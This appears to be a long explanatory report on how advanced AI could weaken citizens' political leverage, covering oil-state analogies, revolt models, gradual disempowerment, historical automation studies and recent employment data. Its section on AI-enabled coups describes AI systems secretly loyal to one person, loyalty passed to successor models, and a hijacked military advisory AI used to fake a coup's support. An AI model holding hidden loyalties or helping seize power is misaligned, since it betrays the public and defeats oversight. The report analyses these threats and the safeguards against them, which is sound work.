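Eibl and Hertog's explanation is that some rulers, including Oman's, faced a credible threat of revolt and provided public services to prevent it. This suggests that a ruler may look after people who bring in no money, as long as they are dangerous. Drago and Laine accept the explanation but doubt that the threat of revolt would protect anyone in an autocracy with advanced AI, because the state could spot rebels early and defeat them with cheap drones. They add that a ruler who gives in to a threat can go back to repression later.

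Norway is the best-known exception to the resource curse. It gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, and its oil fund holds more than $300,000 for each citizen. It had been a stable democracy since 1905, and it had honest officials and working courts long before it found oil. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that were already fairly democratic did not. If AI revenue works like oil revenue, established democracies have less to fear than autocracies.

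AI may not affect governments the way oil revenue does, though. Oil made the governments of Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea less dependent on taxing their citizens, but they still needed them as nurses, clerks and police officers. No country has ever been able to do without its people in all of these roles at once, so we can learn from oil states what happens when a government depends less on its citizens' taxes, but little about what happens when it stops needing its people altogether.

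Drago and Laine offer a way to check whether the curse is taking hold. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country. If that share climbed towards the 30% that Norway gets from oil, or Saudi Arabia's 75%, governments would depend on companies the way oil states depend on oil.

### When it pays a ruler to concede

Economists have a more exact account of how the threat of revolt protects people. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that fear of revolution led the elites of nineteenth-century Europe to give the vote to poor people who would then tax them.

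In their model, a rich minority rules a poor majority. If the poor revolt, they always win and the rich lose everything, but the fighting destroys part of the economy. In most years a revolt would destroy too much to be worth attempting, so the rich redistribute nothing. Occasionally a revolt becomes worthwhile, and the rich have to offer something to prevent it. If such years are frequent, cash is enough, because the poor expect to be able to threaten revolt again soon and be paid more. If they are rare, the poor expect the payments to stop as soon as the threat passes, so they will settle only for the vote, which lets them set taxes in every later year.

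Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, built a welfare state. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) adds that Bismarck introduced social insurance in the 1880s to win workers' support away from the socialist party, while also banning it.

The historical evidence fits the model reasonably well. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% by 1927. *Crisis without Collapse* cites a study of Europe between 1820 and 1938 in which extensions of the vote followed signs of revolutionary threat. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* points to the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany, after which Denmark, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands made democratic reforms. Acemoglu and Robinson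 accept that changing values, competition between parties and pressure from the middle class probably contributed too, especially to votes for women. The number of revolutions can't be used to test the model, because it assumes that the rich always concede just enough to prevent one.

A simplified version of the logic is that a ruler concedes when

C < p × L

where C is the net cost of the concession, p is the chance of a successful revolt without it, and L is what the ruler would lose. The numbers below are invented. They assume that the elite would lose everything in a revolt and that schools and benefits are enough to prevent one.

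| | Before automation | After automation | After automation, with the elite ten times richer than at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite's wealth (L) | 50 | 100 | 500 |
| Chance of successful revolt (p) | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| Expected loss (p × L) | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Cost of schools and benefits | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Extra profit from better workers | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Net cost of conceding (C) | 6 | 10 | 10 |
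| Result | Concede | Refuse | Indifferent |

In a hypothetical example, schools and benefits cost the elite 10 units before automation, but the elite get 4 back because they employ better-trained workers. Paying a net 6 units is worthwhile because it avoids an expected loss of 10 from revolt. After automation, the elite are twice as rich and so have more to lose, but machine police have cut the chance of revolt to a tenth of what it was, so the expected loss falls to 2. The elite also no longer employ the people they would be educating, so they would pay the full 10 units to avoid that smaller loss.

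The last column shows that a ruler with little to fear might still be generous if it costs little. An elite that would lose everything in a revolt will give up at most a share p of its wealth, which is 20% before automation and 2% afterwards. But 2% of a large enough fortune can pay for everybody's schooling. If the elite's wealth grew by 18% a year, the rate output reaches in Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, it would grow tenfold in about fourteen years, and 2% of it would then equal 20% of the original fortune. People could live as well as before on a tiny share of the total, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues mean by relative disempowerment.

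Mass unemployment on its own makes revolt more likely in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, because people with no wages have little to lose. The pessimistic result therefore requires machines that can suppress a revolt to arrive before, or soon after, the machines that take people's jobs. That may not happen. If physical work takes much longer to automate than office work, a government could face millions of unemployed graduates while it still depended on human police officers. Which column of the table applies depends on how much AI lowers a rebellion's chance of success, and nobody has measured that.

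The model also assumes that elites cannot take the vote back once they have granted it. Acemoglu and Robinson justify this by saying that people are hard to exclude once they have formed parties. Their follow-up article, *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2001), lets the elite overthrow democracy. Because democracies redistribute, they give the rich a reason to mount a coup, and very unequal countries are less likely to stay democratic. Advanced AI could both increase inequality and make it easier to exclude people.

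### Votes, property and resistance

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, responds to the argument that AI will disempower people by saying that they will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Governments in rich democracies are wary of cutting pensions even though most pensioners have stopped working, which is some evidence that votes can protect people without jobs. But those governments still need workers and soldiers, who expect to draw pensions themselves one day, so the example cannot show how well votes would protect people in a country where hardly anybody worked.

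Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue, but they expect politicians to rely on AI to advise them, draft their laws and interpret existing law, until the vote has little effect on what the state does. This could happen, but citizens could also use AI to read legislation and catch officials out, and Kulveit and colleagues give no reason to expect the state always to have the better system.

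People who lose their jobs also keep their property, and those who own enough shares or land can live on the income and retain some influence. People who own little lack this protection, and owners depend on courts and police to enforce their claims.

Governments could try to spread the income more widely. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) says that some form of basic income may become necessary under near-full automation, but that owners would move their capital abroad to avoid paying for it unless countries coordinated. *Token Taxes* urges governments to tax AI use now, while they still have a reason to care about workers. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest distributing power as well as money by giving every citizen a key to a portion of the country's compute, which only that person could activate or lease out. Citizens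 could then withhold compute as workers now withhold labour. This would work only if the government could not cancel the keys of people who did so.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) doubts that elites would agree to any such scheme once they no longer needed the rest of the population. He even suggests that AI companies could go on strike against whole countries by cutting off services that everyone depends on, though he presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome.

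Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual disempowerment leaves out conflict. He says every feedback loop in Kulveit and colleagues' account makes things worse, while people slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He thinks expectations about AI will start political fights well before the technology can do everything people fear. Kulveit and colleagues, replying to a version of this objection, think resistance will be difficult because companies that profit from AI will use their money to influence politics and public opinion. Both sides are predicting how people will behave in a situation that has not yet occurred. Jedlička's criticism at least shows that steady decline is only one possibility, and that mass unemployment might instead lead to bans, riots or a change of government.

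### AI-enabled coups

A coup leaves much less time for resistance. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is the most detailed account of how AI could help someone carry one out. It focuses on AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, hacking and political strategy, and on robots that can fully replace soldiers. Both were far beyond anything that existed when it was written.

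Anyone planning a coup today has to persuade soldiers to join. In established democracies soldiers rarely do, partly because each expects the others to stay loyal. AI systems might simply obey. A president who is the lawful commander-in-chief can plausibly insist that robot soldiers follow his orders. If designers train the robots to follow both the law and the president without settling which comes first, the robots might carry out an illegal order. A president could also replace civil servants with AI that puts presidential directives first and barely checks whether they are legal.

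AI systems could also be secretly loyal to one person or group while appearing to serve everyone else. Forethought, which compares such a system to a human spy, thinks the heads of AI companies are the most likely to create one, because they could have obedient AI systems do the work that employees might otherwise notice and report. One generation of AI could pass the loyalty on to the next, until an army bought systems that obeyed someone outside its chain of command. Researchers have already trained models to deceive users about their intentions, but Forethought says this deception was basic and easy to discover. Detection methods will improve too, so it is unclear whether a secret loyalty could survive serious inspection. That may depend on how much access the inspectors get.

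A few people could also have exclusive access to AI that is much more powerful than anyone else's. Companies already use their best models internally for months before releasing them. If AI took over AI research, the gap between internal and public models could grow, and fewer employees would need access to the internal ones. People with such a lead could hack into an army's systems or plan a campaign to dismantle the courts. They could also build weapons in secret, even if the army had not automated anything.

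The possible plotters would probably take different routes:

| Who might attempt it | How AI could help | What would have to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Head of state | Officials and soldiers that put the leader's orders above the law | Wide use of AI in ministries or the armed forces |
| Senior officers | Control of autonomous units, or of an AI system that advises the rest of the army | Widespread reliance on those units or that advice |
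| Head of an AI company | Secret loyalties, or a privately built robot force | A large lead over rival companies and weak outside inspection |

Someone might also gain this kind of power without planning to. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes governments gradually coming to depend on a company's AI for critical operations, which would give the company unintended political power.

That dependence might make rulers more cautious. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) draws on the political scientist Milan Svolik's work on why rulers both need and fear their armed forces. A president who replaces generals with AI no longer has to worry about them, but does have to worry about whoever supplies and maintains the AI. So the ruler best placed to automate an army has a selfish reason to want it strictly inspected.

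### Coups that depended on people

In August 1991, eight senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home and sent tanks into Moscow. Siegelbaum's *The August Coup* recounts that soldiers and elite KGB units refused to fire on the demonstrators or disperse them, and the coup's leaders soon gave up. According to The Moscow Times (2011), the generals despised Gorbachev but refused because they had no faith in the plotters and suspected that the army would be blamed for any bloodshed, especially since the plotters would not put their orders in writing.

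A robot has no career to protect, so it would have no such reason to refuse unless its designers gave it one. But designers could build it to accept only orders that it recorded and sent to several institutions, which would create the paper trail the Soviet plotters wanted to avoid.

The generals' doubts about the plotters also mattered because of how coups succeed. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* summarises the political scientist Naunihal Singh's argument that a coup depends on coordination within the security forces. Officers cannot easily tell whether a coup will work, and backing the losing side is extremely dangerous, so each tries to guess what the others will do. In one of Forethought's scenarios, plotters hack the AI system that advises an army and use it to tell every officer that the coup already has broad support. If machines controlled by one person replaced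 the officers and soldiers, that person would not need to convince anyone in the force that a coup would succeed.

Officials can also stop a coup. When right-wing troops seized Berlin in the Kapp Putsch of 1920, civil servants refused to work for the new government, and it collapsed within days.

South Korea's President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. Diritti Comparati's *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea* calls this an attempted self-coup, in which a sitting leader tries to seize more power. Citizens and lawmakers barricaded the entrances, and the assembly voted to end martial law within two and a half hours, according to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*. A court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment in February 2026, and both he and the prosecution appealed.

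The South Korean case is weaker evidence about refusal than the Soviet one because many people obeyed. According to Newsday, the Constitutional Court ruled that the national police chief had carried out Yoon's orders although he clearly knew they were unlawful. Still, the Council on Foreign Relations observed that the police and the military were not aggressive, which may have given the lawmakers the time they needed.

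Soldiers sometimes destroy a democracy themselves. In Chile in 1973, the armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende and ended 46 years of democratic rule. His coalition had won 44% of the vote six months earlier, up from 36% in 1970. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that he could do little once the military had turned on him. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, all of them with human soldiers. Soldiers have a veto because they are needed, but they do not always use it on the public's behalf. Machines that reliably refused to take part in any coup would be an improvement on many human armies.

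### Proposed safeguards and their weak points

Forethought recommends rules that would make a coup difficult even for a powerful insider. AI systems should obey the law and refuse to help anyone evade security or make an AI secretly loyal to someone. No single person should command enough military AI to take over the country. More speculatively, it suggests forbidding autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, and fitting them with a simple off-switch that works even if the AI does not behave as intended.

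Independent auditors would check for hidden loyalties, and security measures would apply to chief executives as well as junior staff. Legislators from every major party would learn what the most powerful systems can do. A determined leader might remove some of these protections, but doing so would alert others. Forethought also expects many potential plotters to be opportunists who would never try unless they got an easy chance.

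Slow military procurement might provide some protection without any new rules. Armies are cautious about automation, and Forethought says that today's military AI follows instructions while human operators remain responsible for obeying the law. But fear of a rival could push armies to automate faster. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) expects commanders to conclude that AI should replace human operators because it is faster and possibly cheaper. It suggests that countries might benefit from insisting that their adversaries keep humans in control. Caution about automating a whole army may not be enough protection, since past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions. How quickly armies would give lethal authority to AI this capable is uncertain, and peacetime purchasing may be a poor guide to what they would do in a crisis.

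Buying from rival suppliers would help because one company's systems could watch another's, and no single company could subvert the whole army. This works only if the suppliers are independent. If several manufacturers used the same company's AI to design their weapons, a secret loyalty or a security flaw could spread to all of them. For the same reason, Forethought opposes merging AI development into a single national project unless other dangers make it necessary. It concedes that a merger could make it harder for foreign spies to steal AI models and reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety.

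AI that obeys the law would be the most direct replacement for a soldier's conscience, but in a coup people often disagree about what the law is. If AI systems deferred to a court, the judges could stage a coup. If the systems followed the intentions of the people who wrote their rules, those people would have too much power. If the systems followed only the text of the rules, a lawyer might find a loophole.

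The South Korean constitution gives the president the power to declare martial law, and it took a trial to establish that Yoon's use of it was insurrection. A robot outside the National Assembly would have had to decide that same question on the night itself. Forethought has no test results showing that an AI system could make such a judgement reliably. It recommends testing models on as many strange and controversial cases as people can invent before anyone relies on them.

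## What earlier automation did to jobs, votes and unrest

Machines have been replacing workers for more than two centuries, so history offers a partial test of the arguments about advanced AI. The effects of machines are hard to isolate because wars, bad harvests, recessions and foreign competition also put people out of work, often in the same places and years. The most useful studies therefore compare places or people that were much alike except that machines reached only some of them. They find that automation did lasting damage to particular workers and towns, and that it contributed to riots and protest votes even when unemployment was far below mass levels.

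### Wages in early industrial Britain

British industrialisation is the precedent people cite most often for AI, and one of the hardest to interpret. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, argued that workers gained little from its early decades, a period he named after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of factory workers in 1845. In Allen's explanation, new technology raised the rate of profit from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% by the middle of the nineteenth. Owners invested those profits until there was enough capital for wages to catch up. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages rose by 123% and output per worker by 90%. This resembles the race between automation and capital that Korinek and Suh modelled, except that workers fell behind for about sixty years before they caught up.

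Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, repeated the exercise with newer estimates of national output and found a much smaller gap:

| | Allen | Crafts |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per worker, 1780–1840 | 46% | 38% |
| Growth in real wages, 1780–1840 | 12% | 18% |
| Labour share in 1800 | 56% | 56% |
| Labour share in 1860 | 44% | 60% |

Allen and Crafts disagree most about the labour share, because the result depends on which prices are used to adjust wages. Economists measure living standards by dividing wages by the cost of what workers buy, but to measure the labour share they should use the price of what workers produce. That price was falling fast for British manufactures such as cotton cloth. Allen had no good index of those prices, so he used the cost of living for both measures. Crafts concludes that the economy grew slowly, not that the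 gains from growth went to the rich, and says economists should look elsewhere for a precedent for AI.

Pay lagged behind output for decades on either account. But Britain industrialised only once. During the same years, the Napoleonic Wars and tariffs on imported grain raised food prices, and the population grew by more than 1% a year. National figures alone therefore cannot show how much of the lag machines caused.

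### Industrial robots and imports from China

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, used a better method to isolate the effect of the technology across 722 American commuting zones, which are areas where people both live and work. Comparing areas that had many robots with areas that had few could mislead, because a car maker might install robots during a strike or a sales boom, which would itself affect local jobs. They therefore predicted each area's exposure to robots from two things that such local events could not influence: the area's mix of industries in 1970, and the number of robots that the same industries added between 1993 and 2007 in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the United States in robotics.

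Suppose European car makers added 8 robots per thousand workers. An American area with 20% of its jobs in car making would then have a predicted exposure of 1.6 robots per thousand workers from that industry, and an area with 2% would have 0.16. A strike in Ohio would not lead European car makers to buy robots. So if employment falls further in the first area, a local dispute that led firms both to buy robots and to cut jobs is not a good explanation.

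The method could still fail if something else were hurting the same industries in every country. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that the most exposed areas had followed the same trends as other areas between 1970 and 1990, before robots spread. Their results also held when they allowed for Chinese imports, and the car industry alone did not explain the results.

Acemoglu and Restrepo found that one extra robot per thousand workers, roughly the American increase between 1993 and 2007, lowered the share of local people in work by 0.39 percentage points and local wages by 0.77%, relative to areas with no exposure to robots. That is about six jobs lost for every robot. Most of these jobs were outside factories, because households with less to spend cut back on building work, shopping and personal services. These cutbacks accounted for about two thirds of the fall in demand for local labour. They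 found no group that gained, not even people with postgraduate degrees.

The national loss was smaller, at about 0.2 percentage points or 400,000 jobs, because cheaper goods and higher profits benefited people elsewhere. This estimate is less certain than the local one because it depends on a model of trade between areas. When the researchers extended the period to 2014, the local employment effect was 40% smaller and the wage effect 40% larger. They suggest that some of the lost employment may have returned as wages fell.

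Automation did not affect every country in the same way. *We Were the Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) summarises a German study which found that new service jobs made up for the factory jobs lost to robots. But factories offered fewer openings to people starting work, and low- and medium-skilled workers earned less.

The surge in Chinese imports, often called the China shock, is a useful comparison because automation did not cause it. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson had already estimated its effects with a similar method in 2013, using Chinese exports to other rich countries to separate the effect of China's growth from that of problems in the US economy. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated that the imports lowered the share of people in work by about one percentage point in the average area, 2.5 times as much as robots did. In a 2021 follow-up, *On the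 Persistence of the China Shock*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that employment rates in the hardest-hit areas were still lower in 2019, although the surge had levelled off around 2010.

The China shock suggests that much of the damage robots do to a town occurs whenever its dominant industry stops hiring, whatever the reason. Economists had often assumed that people would move away or change trades within a few years, but many did not.

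### Telephone operators

In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. Over the next two decades, AT&T, then the country's largest employer, replaced operators with mechanical switches that let callers dial for themselves. By 1940 it had converted more than half of the American telephone network, one city at a time.

*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares cities that switched to dial telephones at different times. For example, Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, switched in 1939. The study covers 2,845 cities, 261 of which had switched by 1940. The number of young women working as telephone operators fell by 50% to 80% after a city switched.

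Feigenbaum and Gross traced the operators, many of whom had changed their names on marrying, by linking census records to family trees on a genealogy website. They compared the operators with similar women from the same neighbourhoods. Ten years later, operators who had been over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working if their city had switched. Among operators of all ages who still worked, the changeover raised the chance of having moved to a lower-paying occupation by about 10 percentage points. A government survey from the time found that 51 of 78 women who lost operator jobs in two cities had found other work within a year, 18 of them with the telephone company, but many had been unemployed for a while and now earned less.

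Young women who reached working age after the changeover fared much better. They were as likely to have a job as earlier cohorts, and more of them worked as typists, secretaries and waitresses. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross take this as a sign that employers invent new uses for workers who become available.

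This is some of the best evidence that an economy can replace the jobs it loses, but it is not conclusive. The changeover eliminated operator jobs equal in number to 0.66% of the young women studied. The estimated change in their overall employment is close to zero, with a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points either way, so the results do not quite rule out the possibility that nothing replaced those jobs. Nor do they rule out a 10% fall in wages. The recovery also seems to have been weaker in manufacturing cities and in places where the Great Depression had reduced demand.

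### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

English farm labourers had fewer alternatives. Threshing, or beating grain loose from its husks, provided up to half of their winter income. A horse-driven threshing machine let one worker do the work of five, and a water-driven one the work of ten. In August 1830, labourers in Kent began the Captain Swing riots, named after the mythical leader whose signature appeared on threatening letters. Over the next two years, rioters burned farm buildings, broke machines and attacked officials in more than 3,000 incidents.

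In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) located threshing machines by searching old newspapers for farm sales and manufacturers' lists of clients. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with machines and 13.6% of parishes without them. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, so Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes with different soils. Heavy clay was bad for growing wheat, the only crop worth threshing by machine at the time. Parishes with heavy soil had fewer machines and fewer riots in 1830, but before then they had been no calmer than other parishes.

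By this method, each extra machine led to between 6.4 and 6.6 more riots. Those estimates are too high to take literally, because the average parish had only 0.3 riots. The newspapers missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had advertisements mentioning one. If the newspapers missed machines at that rate everywhere, each machine in the data stands for about nine real ones, and the effect per real machine is closer to 0.7 riots. The evidence for the direction of the effect is much stronger than the evidence for its size.

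The riots broke out even though there was little unemployment. A few years later, winter unemployment was 7.6% where the machines had spread and 5.5% where they had not. Labourers rioted over a sudden loss of income in places where they had nothing else to live on. The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of England nearest to manufacturing towns, where labourers could more easily find factory work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the commons on which poor families used to graze animals.

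The government sent in the army, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. But Caprettini and Voth cite researchers who credit the riots with helping to bring about political reform, including the 1832 extension of the vote. That supports Acemoglu and Robinson's argument that elites concede when they fear revolt.

### Robots and the radical right

In recent decades, people who have lost out to automation have mostly reacted through their votes. Anelli and colleagues studied elections in 14 western European countries between 1993 and 2016, and used robot adoption in other countries to isolate the technology's effect, much as Acemoglu and Restrepo had done. Districts with more exposure to robots shifted towards nationalist and radical-right parties. Left-wing parties did not gain votes, and the mainstream left may have lost some.

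They also estimated each voter's exposure from age, sex, education and the jobs that similar people in the region used to have. This measure includes people whom a count of redundancies would miss, such as a young man who would once have joined the local car plant but now works in a warehouse. More exposed people were more likely to vote for the radical right, less satisfied with democracy, and less confident that they could influence politics. A later article, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021), found that the result held after accounting for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status, and globalisation.

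Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen reached a similar conclusion about the United States in *Political Machinery* (2018). They found that Donald Trump gained more support in 2016 in districts with more exposure to robots, even after they allowed for trade, immigration and the decline of manufacturing. They estimated that if exposure to robots had not risen in the years before the election, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton, making her president. Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point, so a small effect from robots could have changed the result, as could many other small influences.

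Anelli and colleagues review several studies in which import competition moved voters in the same direction as robots did. Voters do not seem to distinguish carefully between the two. In one study, people wanted protection from foreign trade even when technology had caused the job losses. In another, participants who had to choose whom to lay off picked more immigrants when the reason was automation than when it was a general restructuring.

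Stanig told PsyPost that he suspects the decline of labour unions helps explain why voters turned right rather than left, although he and his colleagues had not yet tested this. In an article from Bocconi University, Colantone says automation has one advantage over trade. Firms that buy robots tend to be growing, so governments have more income to tax and redistribute, whereas Chinese competition ruined whole industrial districts.

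### Horses, and the limits of the record

These studies give little support to the idea that automation leads to mass unemployment, but there have never been enough robots to test it. In 2015 the Boston Consulting Group described an aggressive scenario in which the world's stock of robots would quadruple in ten years, adding 5.25 robots per thousand American workers. At the national rate Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated, that would lower the share of people in work by only about one percentage point. However, that rate comes from a period when robots could weld and lift but not keep accounts or teach, so it could be badly wrong for machines that can.

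The recovery after the telephone changeover is also a poor guide to advanced AI. The new jobs went to people because no machine could type letters or wait at tables, but advanced AI could do such jobs too. Feigenbaum and Gross note that AI could affect a far larger share of employment than dialling did, though they expect few occupations to disappear as abruptly. Caprettini and Voth think recent automation has caused little unrest partly because it was gradual and affected few workers at a time, whereas threshing provided the main winter income for the largest group of workers in most counties.

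The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to farm horses, which tractors first made less important and then eliminated. Gregory Clark's *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) reports that the number of working horses in England kept growing long after the steam engine arrived and peaked at 3.25 million in 1901. Railways still needed horses to haul goods to and from the station, and in 1900 a century of evidence suggested that machines create work for horses. The internal combustion engine could do the hauling too, and by 1924 fewer than two million working horses were left. Clark remarks that there was always a wage at which every horse could have stayed in work, but it would not have paid for the horse's feed.

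Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee replied in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015) that people, unlike horses, can do a very wide range of work, often prefer to deal with other people, and can own machines and vote. The first two differences could protect jobs for a time, but owning machines and voting protect only incomes.

The European elections cast some doubt on how well voting would secure redistribution. People who lost out to robots shifted their votes towards parties whose programmes, according to Anelli and colleagues, are not particularly redistributive.

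## Employment data since the arrival of generative AI

Generative AI, which produces text, code and images on request, can do office work that industrial robots and telephone switches could not. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so economists have almost four years of data on employment since then. American employment figures show no sign of mass unemployment, but employers have hired fewer young people in the occupations where AI can do most of the work. AI is a plausible cause, but economists have not been able to separate its effect from those of several other factors.

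### How researchers look for an effect

Nobody directly counts the jobs that AI eliminates, and a firm that hires two trainees instead of five rarely says so, let alone why. Researchers instead score each occupation's exposure to AI, based on how much of its work AI could do or how much people already use AI for it. They then compare employment in more and less exposed occupations before and after late 2022.

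One common set of exposure scores comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to rate how susceptible each task in the Labor Department's catalogue of occupations is to automation by language models. Another measure, the Anthropic Economic Index, tracks what people ask Anthropic's Claude models to do and separates requests that hand a task over to the model from those in which a person works through the task with its help. Bookkeepers, bank tellers and receptionists have high exposure scores, and construction workers have low ones.

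The employment figures come from payroll records or household surveys. Payroll records cover millions of workers but omit people whom no firm has hired. Household surveys, such as the government's monthly Current Population Survey, record whether people are working or looking for work, so they can measure unemployment. But they include few people of any one age in any one occupation, which makes small changes within such a group hard to detect.

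### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is the most detailed payroll study. It uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, on 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. The study follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure.

They found no economy-wide displacement. Employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. These figures are somewhat less reassuring than they seem, because the sample leaves out firms that closed, and the remaining firms grew faster than employers nationally. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate that white-collar employment nationwide has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added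 4.4 million jobs. The same estimate puts white-collar employment 1.5 million below its pre-pandemic trend, but nobody knows whether that trend would have continued without AI.

Workers aged 22 to 25 have fared worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, young people's employment in exposed jobs is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with their employment elsewhere. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

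The published estimate of the employment gap for young workers rose from 13% in August 2025 to 16% in the November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* and 19% in August 2026. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first two came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes affecting each firm as a whole, while the third is a simple comparison of growth rates. By that simpler measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025 and widened by four percentage points over the next eleven months. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), which summarizes the revision, reports that the firm-adjusted estimates still point in the same direction but have become more sensitive to how the model is set up.

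Several details fit the idea that AI is responsible. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over to Claude. In occupations where people mainly use it as an aid, employment was flat or rising, especially for older workers. The decline was also sharpest in the states that use Claude most. The researchers suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained through practice, which would make a new graduate easier to replace than a colleague with twenty years' experience.

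Firms adjusted by hiring less. Young workers in exposed occupations did not leave or lose their jobs at a higher rate than before. Base pay also changed little, although ADP's figures exclude bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. Employers may be slow to change salaries, or AI may be raising pay for some workers and lowering it for others.

### Why a relative gap is not a count of lost jobs

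A gap of 19% does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. In November 2022, about 57 of every 100 young workers in the ADP sample were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. The table shows what happened to a group of 100 young workers split this way, and two invented cases that produce the same gap.

| | Exposed jobs | Other jobs | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 57 | 43 | 100 | None |
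| June 2026, actual | 51 | 47 | 98 | 19% |
| Invented: exposed jobs hold steady and others boom | 57 | 53 | 110 | 19% |
| Invented: exposed jobs shrink and others hold steady | 46 | 43 | 89 | 19% |

If exposed jobs had grown by 10% like the others, there would have been about 63 of them in June 2026 instead of 51. The shortfall of 12 is 19% of 63. About half of it is jobs that existed in 2022 and have since disappeared, and the rest is growth that never happened. Total employment among these young workers fell by only 2%, but the same gap could have occurred if total employment had risen by 10% or fallen by 11%.

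The gap can also widen without anyone being out of work. If a graduate takes a job in a warehouse instead of a call centre, exposed jobs fall by one and other jobs rise by one.

### Interest rates, overhiring, remote work and education

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) argues that higher borrowing costs hurt new workers more than AI did. It also cites the Fed's regional survey of businesses, in which a staffing firm said AI had nothing to do with its larger clients' layoffs. However, an IT services firm had paused hiring while it considered using AI instead, so AI might reduce hiring before it does any of the work.

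To test the interest-rate explanation, Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. The adjustment barely changed their finding that young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Many of the jobs most sensitive to rates are in construction, where AI exposure is low. The sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may understate how much higher rates hurt office jobs. But the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

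Overhiring during the pandemic explains part of the longer decline. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. Roughly the first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise, which took until November 2022. The remaining 17 took exposed jobs well below their relative position before the pandemic. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations barely changed the results. But the decline began more than two years before ChatGPT was released, so generative AI cannot have started it.

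Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation. It may make firms less willing to hire beginners, who learn by working alongside colleagues. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and falling employment. In the ADP data, a similar adjustment reduced the decline only from 18 points to 15. Young people's employment also grew more slowly in exposed jobs that people cannot do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. The two teams used different data and definitions of a junior worker, and neither result settles whether remote work explains the decline.

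The ADP result weakened most when the researchers accounted for the share of graduates in each occupation. The decline halved from 18 percentage points to 9. In a second, slightly different sample, it shrank from 19 points to 6, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The smaller estimates are better if graduates are struggling for reasons other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI harms graduates because it is good at what colleges teach, accounting for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

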